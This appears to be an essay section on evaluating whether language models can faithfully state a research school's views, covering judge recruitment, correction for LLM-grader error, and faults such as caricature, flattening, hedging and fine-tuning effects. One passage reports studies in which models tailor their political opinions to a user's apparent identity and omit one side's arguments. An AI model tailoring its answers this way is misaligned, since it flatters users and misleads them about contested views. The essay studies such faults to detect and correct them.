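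### Few judges, who know one another

A detection test with 19 judges may be impossible for agent foundations, since a 2025 count found eight full-time staff across its active groups. The tester can look for independent researchers and former members, using an eligibility rule set before recruitment. The rule might require judges to accept the proposition and to have worked on the school's problems for at least a year. Well-read critics can help detect outsiders and spot missing premises, but they can't give a recognition rating because the view isn't theirs. Relaxing the rule much further would bring in people who can't tell good answers from weak ones, as happened when physicists from outside the field marked Collins's test.

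The small number of judges matters less if nearly every member of the school takes part, because the tester doesn't have to guess what absent members would have said. The result could still have been different with other texts. With eight judges, reporting what each one chose and why is more honest than giving a percentage with a very wide interval.

Members of a small school also know each other's writing. If they recognised a colleague's style in 20% of pairs and guessed in the rest, their detection rate would be 60% even if the model's statements were flawless, which uses up the whole margin for parity. Judges should therefore flag any text whose writer they think they know. The tester decides beforehand to exclude those pairs from the main result, but also reports the result with them included. Another remedy is for somebody to interview each member and write up the statement for the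 member's approval, which removes most personal habits of phrasing.

Disagreement among the judges is harder to handle. If the premise lists show two branches, the tester should report their ratings separately and have each branch rate the other's genuine statements. Suppose that members recognise their own view in 90% of statements from their own branch and 50% of those from the other. If 90% of one branch and 50% of the other recognise their view in a model's statement, it is as good as a member's. Averaging the ratings across two branches of equal size would give 70%, making it look like a mediocre statement of everybody's view.

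### When an automated grader can stand in

A tester may want to check hundreds of answers, for example to compare prompts or new versions of a model, but members won't read that many. A language model can do some of the checking for narrow questions on which members largely agree, such as whether a text contains a particular premise. It shouldn't replace members' recognition ratings, because it could only predict them.

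The grader will make mistakes, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for them. Members and the grader label the same sample of texts. The grader's sensitivity *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of texts with the premise in which it finds the premise, and its specificity *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of texts without the premise in which it finds none. If the grader then finds the premise in a share *p* of new texts, the corrected share is

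$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and finds the premise in 60% of the model's texts. The corrected share is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The raw figure is too high because the grader counted some texts that only hinted at the premise. If the true share were above 75%, the raw figure would be too low, because the grader would miss the premise more often than it wrongly found it.

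The number of texts that members label limits the precision of the corrected figure. With 100 labelled texts that contain the premise and 100 that don't, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%, however many texts the grader reads. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each kind first, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

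The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate whoever wrote the text. The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.53 when grading one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.18 when grading another's. The paper shows that using one set of error rates for both models in that subject could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

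An ideological Turing test clearly runs this risk, because one set of texts comes from researchers and the other from a fluent language model. Suppose that the specificity of 0.7 holds for members' texts but falls to 0.5 for the model's, and that half the texts of each kind contain the premise. The grader would find it in 60% of the members' texts and 70% of the model's. Correcting both figures with the grader's error rates on members' texts gives 50% and 67%, so the model appears to do better than the school's members. Members therefore need to label a sample of each kind of text. Fiedler recommends checking *J* separately for each model before trusting any correction, and being more cautious the lower *J* is.

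Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test of whether a grader is good enough to replace a person. At least three members label the same 50 to 100 texts as the grader. The tester leaves out one member at a time and checks, text by text, whether the grader or that member agrees more closely with the others. When the labellers are experts, the grader may do up to 20 percentage points worse than the member and still count as a match, because experts' time is expensive. The grader passes if statistical tests show that it matches at least half of the members.

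Six models from 2024 took this test on ten sets of data. On two of the three sets that experts had labelled, none of the models passed without labelled examples in the prompt. After the researchers added four examples, two of the models passed on one of those sets. Newer models may well do better, but a tester can't assume so for a subject as specialised as agent foundations. If only one member has time to label texts, the tester can follow a suggestion from Calderon and colleagues and check whether the grader matches that member's labels better than non-experts do. Prosaic researchers could serve as the non-experts.

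When a school is divided and the labels are yes-or-no, a grader can get the best possible score on their test by always predicting the majority's answer, even if that means ignoring a minority branch completely. If the premise lists show such a branch, the tester should check the grader against that branch's members separately.

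## Finding and correcting faults in a model's statement

A reader who doesn't know a school will seldom notice that a model has left out one of the school's premises. Other faults are easier to see, and a grant reviewer who knows the signs can catch some without asking a member of the school. Almost all the evidence that models commit these faults comes from studies in which they impersonated voters or members of demographic groups, so applying it to research schools is an inference.

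### Caricature

A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes a group from others. In a caricature of agent foundations, members would relate every answer to proofs and decision theory and dismiss experiments.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, found a way to measure this. They had GPT-4 write online posts as a conservative, a woman, an 80-year-old and so on, about 30 subjects that they worded both generally and specifically. They compared each set of 100 posts with posts on the same topic by an unspecified "person", and with posts by the same kind of person on no particular topic. They then placed the posts on an axis running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the group. If *s* is the average position of a set of posts on this axis, the exaggeration score is

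$$E = \frac{s_{\text{group, topic}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{group}} - s_{\text{topic}}}.$$

Posts score 0 if they resemble anyone's posts on the topic, and 1 if they resemble what the group supposedly writes when it has no topic.

Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so asking specific questions may reduce it. Instead of "What is the case for agent foundations?", a reviewer could ask "How would a better definition of an optimiser help someone who is inspecting a trained network?", which a model can't answer with the school's trademark ideas alone. A reviewer can also imitate the measurement by asking the model for a member's view of some topic, an unspecified alignment researcher's view of the same topic, and a member's view with no topic given.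 If the simulated member says much the same with and without a topic, the statement is probably a caricature.

Newer models still exaggerate partisan divisions. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) gave models short descriptions of respondents to a 2020 American election survey and had them play these people, rating their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than the real respondents had reported. All the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats.

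The descriptions listed what each person loved and hated, based on ratings of at least 90 or at most 10. When the researchers deleted these lines, the gap in warmth matched the survey, but the insults continued. Deleting the person's party as well stopped the insults but made the gap smaller than in the survey. Adding that the person loved or hated soccer didn't reduce polarisation.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats every line of a description as an instruction, while people seldom think about most of what a survey asks them. If so, a reviewer who pastes a list of the school's tenets into a prompt may get an answer that emphasizes all of them. It is probably better to leave the list out and check the answer against it afterwards.

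Models may exaggerate more than people do. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that models' guesses about Republicans and Democrats were further from the survey averages than human guesses were. But an exaggerated account can still be more accurate than what the reader already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots playing partisans expressed more extreme views than real partisans did. Democrats had underestimated Republicans' support for green products so much that the Republican chatbot was still more accurate than their own beliefs. A prosaic alignment researcher who thinks agent foundations is philosophy with symbols could likewise learn something from an exaggerated statement of it.

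### One voice for a varied group

A flattened statement describes what "members believe" and omits disagreements among them. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They collected 100 answers from each source for each group and question, and sorted them into five positions. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five positions.

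When the models answered as nonbinary people, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Real nonbinary participants also wrote about using more than one set of pronouns, and about who other people think "qualifies" as nonbinary.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training that rewards a model for the most likely text, so common answers crowd out rare ones. They tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. Their models date from 2023, but Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found something similar in a later model, Llama-3.3-70B, which in 88% of cases put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer to a survey question.

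Asking the same question again is therefore unlikely to reveal disagreements within a school. A reviewer can instead ask the model what members disagree about and who holds each view, then request a separate statement for each branch. For agent foundations, that would mean one statement for Wentworth's approach and another for MIRI's. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. On three of their four models, descriptions of individual people produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels did when the descriptions were at least five sentences long.

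### Rebuttals, hedges and loaded terms

A rebuttal is easy to see because it usually begins with "however" or "critics argue", but a hedge or loaded term can be a single word. A model might write that prosaic researchers "have shown" one thing while agent foundations researchers "believe" another, or call agent foundations work "speculative" where a member of that school would say "theoretical".

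Apparently nobody has counted how often models hedge when asked for one side's case. Anthropic's paired-prompt test counted answers that acknowledged the other side, but it also included other kinds of tasks. There is better evidence on telling a model to be more neutral, which probably makes hedging worse. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose study of perceived slant appears above, also tested this instruction. People then saw less slant and said they would be more interested in using the model, apparently because the answers contained more ambivalent words. Such words may improve an overview of a dispute, but they weaken a statement of one side's case.

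The obvious correction is to delete the offending words. Readers can find them by substituting the name of their own school into the sentence. A prosaic researcher who reads that "prosaic researchers claim to learn from experiments" will notice that "claim" implies doubt. Leaving the search to another model would be risky, because Westwood and his colleagues found that models were poor at judging whether people would see an answer as biased.

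Some hedges belong in the statement. Wentworth concedes that people might solve alignment by luck, and removing that concession would make his school sound more certain than it is. An editor should check whether members of a school have expressed a doubt before deleting it.

### Arguments that no adherent uses

An outsider's argument can be relevant, and even good, without being one that the group's members use. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, and said its view differed because of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The model used the only detail it had about the speaker as a reason for its view.

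To find out how common this was, the researchers also asked people to imitate groups they didn't belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, they made 24 comparisons for each group (six measures on each of the four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, for White people it was only 15 out of 48, so the fault depends on the question as well as the group.

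Wang and colleagues' explanation for this is that members of a group rarely state their identity when they write, so a text that mentions it may well come from an outsider. Something similar could happen with a research school. A member's post about Löb's theorem may never use the words "agent foundations", whereas an outsider's overview of AI safety will. A model asked for "the agent foundations view" could then draw mostly on outsiders' overviews.

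Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a typical name often brought the model's answers closer to what members of the group wrote, though a gap remained, and it worked less well for White people. The equivalent for a research school would be to ask the model for the school's case as particular authors made it in particular texts. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Models may also choose different kinds of argument from people. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026), human debaters responded to attacks on their character with logical rebuttals 59% of the time and with counterattacks on the opponent's character 32% of the time. Gemini 2.5, playing a persona, used rebuttals 75% of the time and counterattacks 18%. A model needn't add insults when it states a school's case, but a sensible reply might not be the one the school's members would give.

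One possible remedy is to restrict the model to arguments that a serious adherent would use, as *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) does in its instructions for simulated debaters. This instruction is easy to add, but a model can't follow it without information about which arguments adherents use. A reviewer can check more by asking who has made each argument and where, and then opening the source. An argument without a traceable source should go into a separate list of the model's own suggestions.

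### Tailoring to the person who asks

A model may also change its answer to suit the user's apparent beliefs. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for an opinion on each of 450 short news items about American policy. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

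When given a description of the user, all 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with that type of person. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, while the most stable model had a total range of 4. Most models also moved towards an opinion the user stated, but Kimi moved away from it. The models that reacted most to the description generally reacted least to the opinion. Users therefore can't easily predict which way an answer will lean, or correct for it while reading.

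Tailoring can be hard to see because an answer needn't mention the asker. Fu and colleagues told the models not to refer to the user's category, but the models' opinions still shifted. Answers omitted one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it had the user's description and 28% when it had the user's opinion. Automated judges produced these percentages and the scores. In a small check, their ratings agreed only moderately with people's, so the direction of the shifts is more reliable than their size.

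The models were giving their own opinions, and a request for somebody else's view may leave less room for tailoring the answer to the user. The check is still worth doing because it is simple. A reviewer can send the request in two new conversations, introducing themselves as a member of the school in one and as a critic in the other. If a premise appears only for the member, or a concession only for the critic, the model is tailoring its statement. Repeating each version a few times helps to rule out chance. The reviewer then uses the statement from a third conversation, in which they don't introduce themselves.

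### Speaking as a member or describing one

A model can be told to speak as a member of the school or to describe what members think. Lutz and colleagues came closest to comparing the two, using five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Some prompts began "You are a Hispanic woman" and others "Think of a Hispanic woman". A third kind used a short interview in which the person had already answered questions about their race and gender, and the model continued as that person.

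"You are" and "Think of" gave similar results, but the interview was usually better. Models used fewer stereotyped words in the interview, and the best model's survey answers were slightly closer to those of real people. The most striking difference was the language of the answers. Although all the prompts were in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in another language when the prompt was "You are" followed by an explicit description of a Hispanic person. The figure was 99% with "Think of" and zero with the interview.

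This didn't fully test speaking as a person against describing one, because the model had to write as the person even after the "Think of" prompt. For a research school, I expect a model speaking as a member to be less likely to add "critics argue" but more likely to overact. A description makes it clear whose view the text contains, but leaves more room for the model's own comments. An interview could open with a researcher explaining what they work on, before the interviewer asks why it matters. None of these three formats has been tested for research schools.

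Giving the model a role doesn't stop it from tailoring its statements to the user. When Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five of the models they tested, the personas changed each model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved it.

### Giving the model the school's own texts

A model that knows a school badly can be given texts by the school's adherents, but *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows how this remedy can go wrong. The researchers had six models reply to posts on X in place of 1,186 users who had replied to the same posts during the 2024 presidential election. The models received either an estimate of the user's political leaning, or the user's profile and 30 of their posts.

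The users' posts helped the models match the users' political side. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republicans were recognisably Republican about 45% of the time with the estimate alone and 95% with the posts. But the models became more partisan than the people they were imitating. When DeepSeek stood in for politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Mistral put hashtags in more than 49% of its replies when it had the users' posts to imitate, compared with fewer than 4% of the real replies. Some slogans, such as #MAGA, appeared up to 10 or 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones. The larger Gemini model reproduced the users' politics best, so exaggeration on this scale isn't inevitable.

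Posts on X contain many slogans and few reasons, and the models had to reply in at most 100 characters. A long essay that sets out its premises is a better source. The model could still repeat a catchphrase without the argument behind it, so that a statement based on Wentworth's post might mention "True Names" in every paragraph without explaining why optimisation breaks other definitions. It could also present one author's view as the school's. Both risks are reasons to supply texts from more than one branch and to ask the model to explain each premise without the author's favourite terms. Nobody seems to have studied whether this works for a research school, but a reviewer can at least compare the result with the texts, which is impossible when the model answers from memory.

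### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen texts, so that it no longer needs them in the prompt. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) used fine-tuning to move three small models to five positions in American politics, ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. The training data included about 22,000 questions and answers based on statements by members of Congress, as well as party manifestos and exercises in ranking statements.

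Fine-tuning separated distant positions much better than prompting. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, an online test of political views, the progressive-left and centrist versions were 2.4 points apart when the researchers only told the models which position to take, and 7.4 points apart after fine-tuning. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart even after fine-tuning. The progressive left was about one point from the ordinary left, and the conservative right was about two points from the ordinary right. Either gap could easily be due to chance.

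Paschalides and colleagues also had the models decide which of 1,000 bills they would co-sponsor, and compared the results with those of real politicians. They conclude that fine-tuning did better here too, but their figures are less clear. They count a model's score as similar to real politicians' scores if it lies within one standard deviation of the average for that position. Of the 15 combinations of model and position, 7 met this standard with prompts alone, 7 with fine-tuning alone and 9 with both.

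These results aren't encouraging for a small school, which may have only a few dozen suitable texts. The important distinctions are also often between similar schools, such as two groups that both want a theory of agency but look for it in different ways. The researchers began their training examples by telling the model that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology", which for a research school would encourage caricature. The published version of their paper is titled *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, but the tests scored the positions models took, not the reasons they gave. Fine-tuning on a research school's texts remains untested, and a reviewer with one grant application to read doesn't need to try it.

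### Letting members criticise a draft

The remedies so far try to improve the statement before any member sees it, but members can also read a draft, say what is wrong with it and let the model revise it. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted group statements from these opinions. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the most popular one, and the model revised it in response. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not.

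The Habermas Machine, which was built to find common ground among people who disagreed, shows that a model can use criticism to produce a text that more people accept. A school's case has a different purpose, and a model that revised it to satisfy every critic might remove the premises that only one branch holds, leaving another flattened statement. The tester should therefore group the criticisms by branch and ask the model to correct errors but report disagreements between members as disagreements.

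The members who rate the revision should be different people from those who criticised the draft, because critics may approve it just because it contains their own words. With a dozen members, judges run out quickly. A revised statement also no longer shows what the model could do unaided, so a tester who wants to know whether the model passes an ideological Turing test should score the first draft. For a reviewer who only needs an accurate statement, revision based on members' criticism is the most promising remedy, and the only one that can add a premise neither the model nor the reviewer knew was missing, though it too is untested for research schools.

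### A worked revision

Statisticians have argued for about a century over what probability is for. Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them as data come in. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to errors if people used it repeatedly. Suppose that someone mentions using Bayesian methods and then asks a model for the frequentist case. (Both the answer and the revision are invented.)

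> As your own Bayesian work suggests, there is more than one way to do statistics. Frequentists all cling to the ritual of testing at the 5% level and refuse to let prior knowledge influence a study. They rely on p-values because a small one shows that the hypothesis being tested is probably false. They also consider their methods objective, although critics have shown that this objectivity is an illusion.

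A revised version might read:

> Frequentists want methods whose error rates they can know in advance, whichever hypothesis is true. A method for calculating 95% intervals, for example, should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold. Researchers can use prior knowledge to design a study, but this guarantee should not depend on how likely anyone thought each hypothesis was. Frequentists disagree about what a single test shows. Followers of Ronald Fisher treat a small p-value as evidence against the hypothesis being tested, while followers of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treat the test as a rule for making decisions. The latter choose beforehand how often they are willing to be wrong.

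| Wording in the first version | What the revision does | Fault removed |
|---|---|---|
| "As your own Bayesian work suggests" | Deletes it | Tailoring to the asker |
| "refuse to let prior knowledge influence a study" | Says where frequentists use prior knowledge and where they don't | Caricature |
| "cling to the ritual" | Deletes it | Loaded terms |
| "Frequentists all" | Describes two branches | Flattening |
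| "a small one shows that the hypothesis being tested is probably false" | Replaces it with the argument from error rates | An argument no adherent uses |
| "although critics have shown that this objectivity is an illusion" | Deletes it | A rebuttal inside the case |

An editor who knew no statistics could have caught the remark about the asker's own work, the word "ritual" and the critics' rebuttal. The mistake about p-values is harder to spot because it sounds like something a frequentist would say. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and careful frequentists have spent decades correcting people who confuse the two. Deleting the faulty sentence would still have left the paragraph without its main premise, that a method's error rates should be known in advance. The editor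 would have had to get that premise from a frequentist or a frequentist's writing.
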